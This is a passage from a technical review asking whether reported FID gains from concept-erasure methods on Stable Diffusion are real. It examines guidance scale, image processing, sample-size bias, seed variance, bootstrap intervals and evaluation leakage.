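It is doubtful that MACE reliably improves FID, because two results show FID getting worse. To find out whether the original improvement was real, someone would need to run the original weights on the original 30,000 captions, ideally with several seeds.

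The evidence that MACE made pictures match their prompts less well is much more consistent. CLIP score fell by about 6% in the original paper and by 10% and 8% in the later ones. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) found the same with a different question-answering test, where the score for concepts that MACE should have left alone fell from 77.6 to 67.9.

### Methods without a clear improvement

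AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against attacks, had a worse FID than the base model in all three papers that tested it, by 0.6 to 3.4 points when erasing nudity. Receler's FID was also worse in the test by Komaei Koma and colleagues, at 18.18 compared with the base model's 17.87. RECE's FID was 0.09 better than the base model's in that test but 0.28 worse in the test by Yousaf and colleagues, so its small gain doesn't appear to be reliable.

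*SAeUron* (2025) describes a method that finds a model's internal features for a concept and suppresses them during image generation. Its FID was 61.43 on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. The paper compares this score with those of nine other erasure methods but not with the unmodified model's, so it's unclear from this score whether quality rose or fell.

### What human raters preferred

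Human ratings are rare in this field. Yousaf and colleagues list how the developers of 12 safety methods measured quality on harmless prompts, and only Safe Latent Diffusion had a human study.

Amara and colleagues asked 11 people to compare pictures from the original Stable Diffusion with pictures from a changed model. Each person saw 50 pairs in random order and judged which picture looked better, which had fewer distortions and which matched the prompt more closely. They preferred the original model to both UCE and AdvUnlearn, although UCE nearly tied with it on matching the prompt.

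The study's pictures showed concepts related to the erased one, such as a tiger after "cat" was erased. Erasure is most likely to damage these related concepts, so the result is weaker evidence about everyday scenes like those in COCO-30K. The study also didn't cover DES or SAGE, the methods with the largest FID gains for nudity.

Amara and colleagues also used an automatic scorer trained on human feedback. After UCE erased "lock", related pictures' average score for beauty rose from 76.7 to 78.5, but their score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 85.2 to 78.9. The rise in beauty was less than twice its margin of error, so it may have been chance. Someone who looked only at the beauty score could still have concluded that erasing "lock" made the pictures more attractive.

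## How can FID fall when the images have not improved?

FID can fall by chance. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) point out in *The FID Lottery* that most papers report just one score, from one trained model and one sampling seed. But some causes lower FID every time someone runs the test, without improving any image. These causes usually show up in other measurements, such as CLIP score or a Fréchet distance that uses a different network's features.

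### Weaker prompt-following

The guidance scale has a large effect on FID. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, tested the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5 on COCO-30K at two scales. The model scored 8.78 at a scale of 3, which they say gives its best FID, and 13.45 at a scale of 8, close to the common choice of 7.5. This difference of 4.67 points, with no change to the weights, is more than three times the largest gain that MACE or DES showed.

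Yin and colleagues did not take a lower FID to mean better images. They built two versions of a faster image generator and used a scale of 8 for the one meant to look good.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Score Identity Distillation for Data-Free One-Step Text-to-Image Generation*, give more of the curve. They trained fast versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with four different guidance scales:

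| Guidance scale | FID | CLIP score | Precision | Recall | Predicted preference (photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.71 | 0.302 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 26.80 |
| 2 | 9.56 | 0.313 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 27.03 |
| 3 | 13.21 | 0.314 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 27.11 |
| 4.5 | 16.59 | 0.317 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 27.30 |

Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to real photographs in feature space. Recall is the share of real photographs that lie close to generated pictures, so it falls when a model's output lacks variety. The last column comes from a network that predicts which pictures people will prefer.

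FID nearly doubled from the lowest guidance scale to the highest, which would normally mean much worse pictures. But the pictures matched their prompts better, and precision and predicted preference also rose. Of the other measures, only recall got worse. Strong guidance makes a model produce the most typical version of each prompt, so its pictures fit their captions but resemble one another. COCO's photographs are very varied, and the missing variety raises FID by more than the closer fit lowers it.

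The change in CLIP score can be small enough to miss. Between scales of 3 and 2, FID improved by 3.65 points while CLIP score fell by 0.001.

Lowering the scale improves FID only up to a point. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) tested the image model DiT-XL/2 at scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and FID was lowest at 2. At a scale of 1, recall averaged 0.75 but precision was only 0.4 to 0.65. At 8, precision reached 0.89 while recall fell to 0.025.

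An intervention could have the same effect as a lower guidance scale even if nobody changes the setting. Another way to write the guidance formula is:

prediction used = (prediction without prompt) + w × (difference the prompt makes)

If an edit shrinks the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions by a fifth and leaves the unprompted prediction alone, the edited model with w still at 7.5 behaves like the base model at a scale of 7.5 × 0.8 = 6. Real edits won't shrink every difference equally, but retraining a text encoder to bring the embeddings of different prompts closer together, as DES does, could plausibly weaken the effect of prompts.

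FID and CLIP score would then fall together, as they did with MACE and DES. But the sizes of the drops don't match well. MACE's CLIP score fell by about 6% and its FID by 0.6 points, whereas the models in the table lost under 5% of their CLIP score while their FID fell by almost 8 points. If MACE does weaken prompt-following, it probably also does something that raises FID. SAGE's CLIP score hardly changed, but the step from 3 to 2 in the table shows that this doesn't rule out weaker guidance.

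The explanation therefore remains a hypothesis for any method not yet tested across guidance scales. The test is to run the base model at several scales and plot FID against CLIP score. If the edited model falls on the base model's curve, weaker prompt-following is enough to explain its lower FID. If its FID is lower than the base model's at the same CLIP score, something else has changed. Weaker guidance should also raise recall and lower predicted preference, so these measures offer further evidence.

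### Defects that add variety

Because FID compares only averages and covariances, broken pictures can lower it by adding variety if a model's pictures vary too little.

Suppose there is only one feature, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for real photographs, and an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for the model's pictures. The distance is then 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If 5% of the model's pictures are replaced with defective ones, half of them 2.5 units above the model's average and half 2.5 units below it, the average stays at 0.3, but the variance becomes 0.95 × 0.7² + 0.05 × 2.5² = 0.78. The standard deviation rises to about 0.88, and the distance falls to about 0.10.

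| Share of defective pictures | Standard deviation | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.24 |

Even with one picture in five broken, the score is slightly better than with none. But the score also depends on where the defects lie. If the whole 5% lay 2.5 units above the model's average, they would pull that average further from 0, and the distance would rise to about 0.20.

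Stable Diffusion's images do vary too little in at least one respect. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split FID into contributions from different directions in feature space, each a weighted combination of the 2,048 features. One direction combines brightness, weather and whether a scene is indoors. Images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 had the same average along this direction as COCO's photographs, but only 0.56 times the variance.

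That direction contributed 3.8% of an FID of 14.6, or about 0.55 points. An edit that made the lighting in some pictures strange could lower FID by part of that amount. Along another direction, related to food, the pictures already varied more than the photographs, so more variety there would raise FID.

In an extreme case, Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the averages and covariances of their Inception features were close to those of a set of real photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a second set of real photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. Both scores are high partly because the sets are small. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common alternative to FID, was also slightly better for the noise. The experiment shows that terrible images can get a good score, but not how often FID misleads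 in practice, because no ordinary safety intervention tunes pixels against the reference set.

FID can also miss a loss of variety. Chen took the features of real images and shrank the differences between them, slightly in some sets and greatly in others. The sets that lost more variety should have scored worse, but FID ranked them that way in only 27 of 100 comparisons. Each set had just 200 images, and FID might rank larger sets more accurately.

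Chen proposes a score called ZID, which ranked all 100 pairs correctly. ZID also comes with a signed reading that can indicate whether a set of images varies too much or too little. FID can't make this distinction because it is a distance and has no sign. In the DiT-XL/2 test, the reading indicated too much variety at a guidance scale of 1 and too little at 2, 4 and 8. For an edited model, a reading like this would help show whether a lower FID came with more variety.

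If scattered defects have lowered FID, most of the fall should come from the covariance term, and the distance between the averages should change little. Authors could easily report the two parts separately. Precision should also fall, because defective images seldom lie close to real photographs across all the features. CLIP score may barely change if the subject is still recognisable, but people looking through a random sample should notice the defects.

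### Matching ImageNet's categories

Inception-v3's thousand categories come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and its features still closely reflect those categories. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) tested whether FID would fall if generated images merely had the right mix of categories.

Researchers used StyleGAN2, an image generator that works without prompts, to make pictures of faces. ImageNet has no category for people, so Inception-v3 labelled many of the faces by their accessories, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a mortarboard. The researchers discarded generated pictures until each label was as common as it was among real photographs. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, although they hadn't changed the generator or edited any of the pictures.

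They then tried to match all the features at once. They generated 250,000 pictures, weighted each one to make FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 pictures according to those weights. They did the same for other subjects, with a smaller pool for dogs.

| Pictures | Original FID | After matching top category | After matching all features | Change in CLIP-feature distance after matching all features |
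|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −4.9% |

For faces, FID fell by two thirds, which would normally count as a breakthrough, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in the images. Images with the highest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the lowest.

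The last column gives the change in the same kind of distance when it uses features from CLIP, which learned from captions instead of ImageNet's categories. This distance fell by only a few per cent, much less than FID did. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point to another comparison in which the CLIP-feature distance was about 40% lower for one model than for another, and the model with the lower distance did produce better-looking pictures. That is evidence against the possibility that the fall was small here only because CLIP's features are less sensitive to improvement.

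KID is less useful for checking FID because it relies on the same Inception features. For faces, KID fell by 87.5%, more than FID did.

This can happen without anyone deliberately selecting pictures. The generator Projected FastGAN trains with the help of a network already trained on ImageNet's categories. On faces, it reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, but its faces were more distorted, and human raters in an earlier study had also judged them worse.

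Erasing nudity might change the mix of categories too. ImageNet's categories include bikinis, brassieres and swimming trunks. If the base model draws these more often than they appear in COCO's photographs, covering people up would bring its mix closer to COCO's, and FID could fall even though the buses and kitchens look the same. If the base model draws them less often, FID could rise. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by counting how often Inception-v3 assigns each category before and after the edit.

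Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful. Drawing on conversations with people who have trained more than 10,000 models, they say that when a simple change in settings improves FID, the pictures usually improve too. They worry more about comparisons between very different models or training methods. An edited model has the same architecture as its base model, which is somewhat reassuring, but erasure adds a new kind of training. Changing the guidance scale, a simple setting, can also improve FID while making pictures less appealing.

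If a better match to ImageNet's categories explains a gain, FID should improve far more than the same distance does with CLIP features.

### Drift towards the reference photographs

COCO's photographs are often cluttered with people and objects, while Stable Diffusion's pictures more often have a single subject and a simple composition. A model can therefore lower its FID by generating busier, more ordinary scenes, whether or not people prefer them.

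Lee and Kim found that the largest single contributor to Stable Diffusion v1.5's FID on COCO was a direction in feature space that ran mainly from cluttered to simple scenes. It accounted for 24% of the FID of 14.6, or about 3.5 points. They interpreted each direction by comparing it with 24 photographic concepts, such as a clean single subject versus a cluttered scene.

Even a small drift could produce gains like those in the erasure papers. If the 3.5 points come almost entirely from the difference in averages, they are proportional to the square of that difference. A drift that closed a tenth of the difference would leave 0.9² = 81% of those points and so lower FID by about 0.7, slightly more than MACE's improvement.

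Lee and Kim also varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps reduce numerical error, and they raised ImageReward, another automatic prediction of human preference. But FID also rose, which counts as worse, and about two thirds of the increase came from the direction from cluttered to simple scenes. A paper that used fewer steps for the edited model than for the base model could therefore report a better FID even though its pictures were worse.

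The reference set determines whether FID rises or falls. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran the same range of steps with six reference sets. As ImageReward rose, FID improved with either of two face collections as the reference, but worsened with COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet.

Lee and Pak attribute this to how widely the images in each set are spread through feature space. A measure of how tightly the images cluster explained about 71% of the variation between sets in how FID responded to more steps. Six sets are too few to confirm this, since faces differ from everyday scenes in many other ways, but the opposite results show that FID's response depends on the reference. On COCO, FID was also more closely related to recall than to precision, which fits the results for guidance.

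The two causes probably overlap. Strong guidance may favour clean, simple compositions, so weakening it could move pictures back towards COCO's clutter. Lee and Kim confirmed that FID on COCO gets worse as guidance rises, but traced the direction of the change only for the number of steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs could cause a similar drift, especially if the training captions resemble the test captions.

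Switching to another network's features may not reveal the drift. Lee and Kim repeated their analysis with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, and the largest contribution again came from a direction related to simple composition. Lee and Pak also found that the effect of more steps still depended on the reference set when they used DINOv2 or KID.

Measuring FID against a different reference set is more informative. If a model's images have only become more like COCO's, not better, the improvement in FID should shrink or disappear when the reference set is a collection of carefully composed photographs. Predicted human preference should stay flat or fall, and the images should look busier.

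### Resizing, compression and copied baselines

Before computing FID, the software resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size for Inception-v3. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that resizing varies enough between programs to change the score. Some common programs don't blur an image enough before shrinking it, which leaves jagged edges and false patterns.

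Parmar and colleagues resized one set of real face photographs in two ways. The FID between the two versions should have been close to zero, but it was 4.36. They then compared faces generated by StyleGAN2 with the real ones. FID was 2.98 when they resized both sets with the better method, and 7.45 when they used the worse method for only the generated faces.

A mismatch like this raises FID. If it affects only the base model's score, the base model looks worse than it is, and the edited model can falsely appear to have improved. Using the same method for both sets doesn't make every score comparable, because FID also depends on which method is used. StyleGAN2's FID was 2.75 with the worse method on both sets, 0.23 points lower than with the better method.

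File format also affects FID. JPEG compression discards detail that people rarely notice, but losing it changes the Inception features. Parmar and colleagues saved real face photographs as JPEGs at a common quality setting and compared them with uncompressed copies. The FID between the two sets was about 21, while the FID for StyleGAN2's generated faces was about 3.

Compression can also lower FID. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on JPEG photographs of churches. FID fell from 4.00 when they saved the generated images without loss to 3.48 when they saved the same images as lightly compressed JPEGs, because the JPEGs shared some of the photographs' compression marks. COCO's photographs are also JPEGs, so saving the edited model's images as JPEGs and the base model's as PNGs might produce a gain that comes only from the file format. The effect may be smaller on COCO, because Parmar and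 colleagues found that compression matters less for larger images.

FID also depends on which copy of Inception-v3 is used. The software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch supply versions with different weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same StyleGAN2 face generator with both and got an FID of 5.30 with TensorFlow's version and 3.69 with PyTorch's. That gap of 1.61 is larger than any gain that MACE, DES or SAGE showed.

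This matters mainly when the two models are scored with different code or settings. Authors often copy older models' scores from earlier papers, which saves time and is sometimes the only option. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warn that small differences in procedure can then rank models in the wrong order.

Zhou and colleagues, for example, scored their own models but took the scores for Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Yin and colleagues. With the training time doubled, Zhou and colleagues' best model reached an FID of 8.15, lower than the original model's 8.78. Even if both groups processed their images identically, this wouldn't show that the faster model produces better images, because the 8.15 comes from a model trained with a guidance scale of 1.5 and the 8.78 from one sampled at a scale of 3.

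Erasure papers could easily have the same problem. If Lu and colleagues had copied the base model's score from Lyu and colleagues instead of using their own, MACE would have shown a small loss rather than a gain.

When a processing error lowers FID, human raters usually see no difference and CLIP score hardly changes. KID may fall too, because resizing and compression also affect it. The most direct test is to save both models' images in the same lossless format and rescore them with the same code. If the gain came from processing, it will disappear.

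## How large must an FID difference be before it means anything?

The FID gains in the erasure papers range from 0.09 to 1.33 points. Even a careful test can produce differences in that range between two equally good models, because FID has two kinds of error. FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average (bias), and it varies between runs because training and sampling involve random choices (variance). Averaging scores from repeated tests reduces variance but not bias.

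### Fewer images, higher FID

Suppose FID used only one feature, and a model's pictures matched the photographs perfectly, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true distance would be zero. But a sample of 100 pictures will typically have an average about 0.1 above or below 0, and a standard deviation slightly off from 1. FID squares both errors, so errors in either direction raise the score. The measured distance will average about 0.015 with 100 pictures and 0.0015 with 1,000.

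Real FID uses 2,048 features, which have over two million variances and covariances to estimate, so the errors add up. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that

FID from N images ≈ FID from unlimited images + K/N

where K is a constant that depends on the model. This means that comparing two models with the same number of images isn't always fair. If one model's score is 10 + 50,000/N and another's is 11 + 30,000/N, the first model is better. With 10,000 images, however, it scores 15 and the second scores 14. With 50,000 images, the scores are 11 and 11.6, and the order is right. Chong and Forsyth found a reversal like this between two networks with the same architecture that they had trained separately.

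They proposed a way to estimate the score for unlimited images:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their Inception features.
2. Compute FID for 15 random subsets, ranging in size from 5,000 to the full 50,000.
3. Plot the scores against 1/N and fit a straight line.
4. Read off the value of the line where 1/N is zero.

In tests, the method used 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000 very accurately. The tests covered older kinds of image generator, not diffusion models.

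Fitting a straight line removes most, but not all, of the bias. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that ordinary FID's error comes mainly from bias, which in the worst case grows with the square of the number of features. In some of their tests on ImageNet, ordinary FID was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images. They also fitted a curve with an extra 1/N² term, which was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the straight line was with 50,000. This could help erasure researchers, who often generate only 10,000.

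Neither method makes a very small test reliable. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) fitted a straight line to scores from subsets of 150 medical images, far fewer than the 2,048 features. This removed only 36% of the error. The number of real images affected the score even more than the number of generated ones.

### Stable Diffusion at three sample sizes

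Published FID scores for the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 rise steeply as the number of images falls. Lu and colleagues reported 14.04 with 30,000 images, and Yousaf and colleagues 17.23 with 10,000. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make the model safer, reported 37.35 for the unmodified model on a test called COCO-3K, presumably with 3,000 images.

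A line through the first two scores has a K of about 48,000:

| Images | Reported FID | FID on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | – | 12.4 |
| 30,000 | 14.04 | 14.04 |
| 10,000 | 17.23 | 17.23 |
| 3,000 | 37.35 | 28.4 |

Sample size could therefore explain about 14 of the 23 points between the highest and lowest scores. The other nine probably come from differences in how the groups processed their images or chose their photographs. If Kumar and colleagues also used only 3,000 photographs, that would have added more bias.

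The prediction of 28.4 is rough because the two scores behind it come from different groups. Other published scores for the same model at 30,000 and 10,000 images give predictions between 26 and 34, all below 37.35. Kumar and colleagues also report an FID of 90.91 for the unmodified model in a separate comparison of training rewards, so scores can differ greatly even within one paper.

The most obvious risk for erasure papers is comparing scores computed from different numbers of images. If a paper tested its edited model on 30,000 images but copied the base model's score from a test with 10,000, the edit would seem to improve FID by about three points even if it had no effect.

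When both models use the same number of images, bias can create a false gain only if the edit changes K. On the line above, K/N is about 4.8 points at 10,000 images and 1.6 points at 30,000. For bias alone to explain the 1.00-point gain Yousaf and colleagues measured for DES, the edit would have had to reduce K by 21%. Explaining MACE's 0.62-point gain after erasing nudity would require a 39% reduction, and explaining its 1.33-point gain after erasing 100 artists would require 83%.

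Changes that large seem unlikely. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, the equivalent of K typically varied by only about 9% between groups of images. But an edit that makes pictures less varied probably lowers K a little, and a 5% reduction would lower FID by about 0.24 points at 10,000 images, which is more than the smallest published gains. Researchers could rule out this effect by extrapolating both models' scores to unlimited images.

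### The FID Lottery

Dufour and colleagues measured the variance in FID with an experiment that few groups could run, using about 100,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. They trained several hundred SiT networks, which generate images of a chosen ImageNet category. In the main test, they trained the same network 25 times with different training seeds, then used ten sampling seeds to generate ten sets of 50,000 images from each trained network. This gave 250 FID scores for what most papers would treat as a single model.

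FID averaged 34.74, with a best score of 33.59 and a worst of 35.69, a gap of 2.10 points that came only from the seeds. Scores for new images from the same network had a standard deviation of 0.137. The 25 networks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438, so retraining moved FID 3.2 times as much as resampling did. An error bar based on new samples from one network leaves out most of the uncertainty about the training method.

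The standard deviation between networks was 1.26% of the average FID, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. Dufour and colleagues measured it for networks of four sizes at many points in training, and it ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. Larger networks and longer training lowered FID but didn't reliably reduce this ratio.

To find out where the variation came from, they changed one random choice at a time. The noise added to images during training produced 77% of the full standard deviation by itself, the initial weights produced 67%, and the order of the training images produced 51%. These percentages total more than 100% because the effects overlap and standard deviations don't add. They also repeated the training with all three choices fixed, leaving only tiny rounding differences. The final weights still typically differed by 5% or 6%, but the standard deviation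 of FID was only 0.047.

The luckiest of the largest networks needed one million training steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after two million. A researcher who compared only these two networks could have mistaken luck for the effect of a new method and reported that the method doubled the speed of training.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by finding a good seed and reusing it. Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 choices of the other training seeds. The initial weights with the best average ranked first for only five of those 15 choices.

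### Tuning the guidance scale

The main test used no guidance. Dufour and colleagues then searched for the guidance scale that gave the lowest FID for each pair of training and sampling seeds, which took about 14 FID measurements per pair. The average FID fell from 34.74 to 7.42, and the coefficient of variation fell from 1.26% to 0.67%. Retraining still changed FID 1.9 times as much as resampling.

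Tuning also changed which networks looked best. Eight of the 25 moved at least five places in the ranking. The best scale was usually similar across networks, but missing it by 0.05 added about as much noise as drawing new images.

Yousaf and colleagues tested every model at the same guidance scale, 7.5, but an edit can change which scale gives a model its lowest FID. A difference measured at 7.5 may therefore partly reflect how far 7.5 is from each model's best scale. Tuning the scale separately for each model would remove that problem.

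The balance between retraining noise and resampling noise depends on the metric. With DINOv2 features, retraining moved the Fréchet distance 4.8 times as much as resampling did, but resampling moved recall more than three times as much as retraining did. Anyone who uses recall to check whether an edit has weakened guidance should therefore average it over several sampling seeds.

### The published gains against seed noise

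Dufour and colleagues advise treating any FID gap below about 2% as inconclusive. Elsewhere they say a gain below 3% or 4% shouldn't count as real unless several training seeds confirm it.

The stricter standard is better for comparing two models that were each trained once, because both scores vary. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.3% × √2, or about 1.8%. About 95% of the differences between equally good models would then be smaller than 3.6%, which is about half a point at an FID of 14.

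The table compares the published gains with this standard. The last column divides each gain by the 1.8% standard deviation.

| Method and erased concept | Source | Fall in FID | Share of base model's FID | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE, 100 artists | Lu and colleagues | 1.33 | 9.5% | 5.2 |
| SAGE, nudity | Yousaf and colleagues | 1.30 | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| DES, nudity | Ahn and Jung | 1.13 | 6.8% | 3.7 |
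| DES, nudity | Yousaf and colleagues | 1.00 | 5.8% | 3.2 |
| MACE, nudity | Lu and colleagues | 0.62 | 4.4% | 2.4 |
| FMN, nudity | Lu and colleagues | 0.52 | 3.7% | 2.0 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | Ahn and Jung | 0.39 | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| EAP, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 0.41 | 2.3% | 1.2 |
| FMN, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| RECE, nudity | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.5% | 0.3 |

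Chance could easily explain the last four gains. It is unlikely to explain the first four, even if some authors reported the best of several versions. The middle two are harder to judge, because researchers who test dozens of edited models should expect a few results of about two standard deviations by chance.

Three studies compared FMN's FID with the base model's. Two found it better, by 3.7% and 0.9%, but Kumar and colleagues found it 2.0% worse, at 38.10 compared with the base model's 37.35. We would expect these results if FMN had no effect on FID.

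DES's gains, by contrast, seem unlikely to be due to chance, because two groups found gains of similar size on closely related versions of Stable Diffusion. Chance is also a poor explanation for MACE's conflicting results on nudity, because the original gain and both later losses are larger than 3.6%.

Most of the larger gains therefore need a systematic explanation, such as weaker guidance or a drift towards COCO's cluttered scenes, unless the pictures really improved. SAGE's advantage over DES is only 0.30 points (1.8%), or one standard deviation, so chance could explain it.

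### Does the standard apply to edited models?

Dufour and colleagues tested one kind of network on one dataset and warn that text-to-image models may vary by a different amount. Erasure also differs from their experiment in two ways that should reduce the noise.

The 1.3% figure comes from networks that were each trained from scratch, whereas an edited model starts from the base model's trained weights, so the two share most of the random choices that shaped Stable Diffusion. The edit adds some randomness, but it is usually short. MACE trains the add-on for each concept for only 50 steps, and UCE uses a formula instead of training, so it has no training seed. The figure is therefore probably too high for most edits, although only repeated edits with different seeds would show by how much.

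If the edit added no randomness, only sampling noise would remain. In the main SiT test, this noise was about 0.4% of FID with 50,000 images. It shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it would be about 0.5% with 30,000 and 0.9% with 10,000. The 95% limit for a difference between two models would then be about 1.4% with 30,000 images and 2.5% with 10,000. The gains Lu and colleagues reported for MACE and FMN, measured with 30,000 images, are well above the limit. The four smallest gains in the table, measured with 10,000 images, are still below it.

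The other difference is that researchers can give both models the same captions and the same starting noise. The two sets of pictures then have much in common. If the captions happen to produce an unusual number of kitchens, both scores move together, and the difference between them moves less. For two scores A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

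If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.07 and are unrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.099, but this falls to 0.044 if the scores have a correlation of 0.8. Pairing the images could therefore distinguish even a 2% gain from sampling noise.

When every edit starts from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an improvement might come from correcting a quirk that another training run wouldn't have produced. Researchers would need to test a method on several independently trained base models to claim that it improves image models in general.

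### An error bar for the difference

The cheapest error bar covers sampling noise and needs no new images. It uses the bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the existing results to estimate how much a score would vary:

1. Generate one picture per caption with each model, using the same captions and the same starting noise, and save the Inception features.
2. Draw 30,000 caption numbers at random from the 30,000 available, allowing repeats.
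3. Compute FID for each model from the pictures for those captions, always using the same photographs.
4. Subtract the base model's FID from the edited model's and record the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times and take the standard deviation of the differences.

The 95% interval is the difference in the original scores, plus or minus 1.96 times this standard deviation. With the illustrative standard deviation of 0.044, a fall of 0.62 would have an interval from 0.53 to 0.71. If the researchers had drawn separate captions for each model, the interval would be more than twice as wide because the scores would not be paired.

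*ORCA* (2026) uses the bootstrap this way for single scores, drawing 100 times from 30,000 images and keeping the set of COCO photographs fixed. It does so because repeated training would have taken too much computing time, as each run took one or two days on four chips.

Bootstrapping can bias FID upward. Because it draws images with repeats, each sample contains only about 63% of the original images, and FID is more biased when there are fewer distinct images. In *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026), one model had an FID of 5.86, but its bootstrap scores averaged 6.14, with a 95% interval of 6.03 to 6.22 that excluded the original score. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reduced this problem by drawing samples of 15,823 images, so that each contained about 10,000 distinct ones.

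Taking the difference between two models' scores removes most of the extra bias, because the bias raises both scores. In *Bernoulli Flow Models*, the rival model's score rose from 6.21 originally to a bootstrap average of 6.48, but the gap between the two models barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.34.

A bootstrap interval applies only to the two sets of weights that produced the images. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) states that its intervals don't estimate variation between training seeds. A claim about the method requires repeating the edit several times with different training seeds.

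*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends training both models with each seed and recording the difference between their scores. For erasure, the base model already exists, so researchers would repeat only the edit. For each comparison, they should sample images from the edited model and the base model with the same new seed. Reusing one set of base images would put the same sampling error into every difference, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

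Suppose five edits change FID by −0.71, −0.48, −0.66, −0.35 and −0.60. The average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.145. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.065. With only five results, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from −0.74 to −0.38. Chance would be an unlikely explanation, but a systematic cause would still be possible.

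Repeating an edit is usually quick. DES, for example, trains in 90 seconds, so nearly all the time needed for five edits would go to generating the images. Researchers who can't generate that many images can still run the bootstrap on the ones they already have.

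## How does test material leak into a safety intervention?

Evaluation leakage occurs when test material, or the scoring tool, influences the intervention being tested. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares it to teaching to the test, or giving away the answers before an exam. Repeating an edit with new seeds can expose a lucky result but not leakage, because every run benefits from the same leak.

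### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews of errors from 17 scientific fields, found leakage in every one, and counted 294 affected papers. Their running list of such errors, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

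Correcting the errors can eliminate a finding. Four studies had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a much older method. After Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the leakage, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better.

Their taxonomy has eight types. The last column gives possible counterparts in image safety:

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong | Possible counterpart |
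|---|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers train and test on the same data | Preserving the exact captions used for scoring |
| Joint pre-processing | Researchers process training and test data together | Computing preservation statistics from all of COCO |
| Joint feature selection | Test data help decide which inputs the model uses | Choosing which layers to edit by their COCO score |
| Duplicates | The same example appears in both sets | A test prompt that reappears in training |
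| Illegitimate features | The model uses information it shouldn't have, such as a proxy for the answer | Training on the score that the paper will report |
| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data later than the test data | Rarely relevant |
| Non-independence | Training and test examples share a source | Training prompts built like the test prompts |
| Sampling bias | The test set doesn't represent the cases the claim covers | Testing everyday scenes and claiming better quality in general |

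Kapoor and Narayanan studied science that uses machine learning. They left out research on machine-learning methods, which includes most safety work, so their counts don't show how common leakage is in papers on concept erasure.

### Preserving COCO captions

Many erasure methods protect a list of harmless prompts, called a preservation set or retain set, while they remove the unwanted concept. UCE does this with a formula. It chooses new cross-attention weights W that make the following sum as small as possible:

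Σ (erased concepts) ‖Wc − v‖² + Σ (preserved concepts) ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

Here c is a concept's embedding, W₀ is the original weights, and v is the output for a harmless substitute, such as "art" in place of an artist's name. The first sum removes the concept, and the second keeps the output for preserved concepts close to the original. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) notes that the calculation needs no images.

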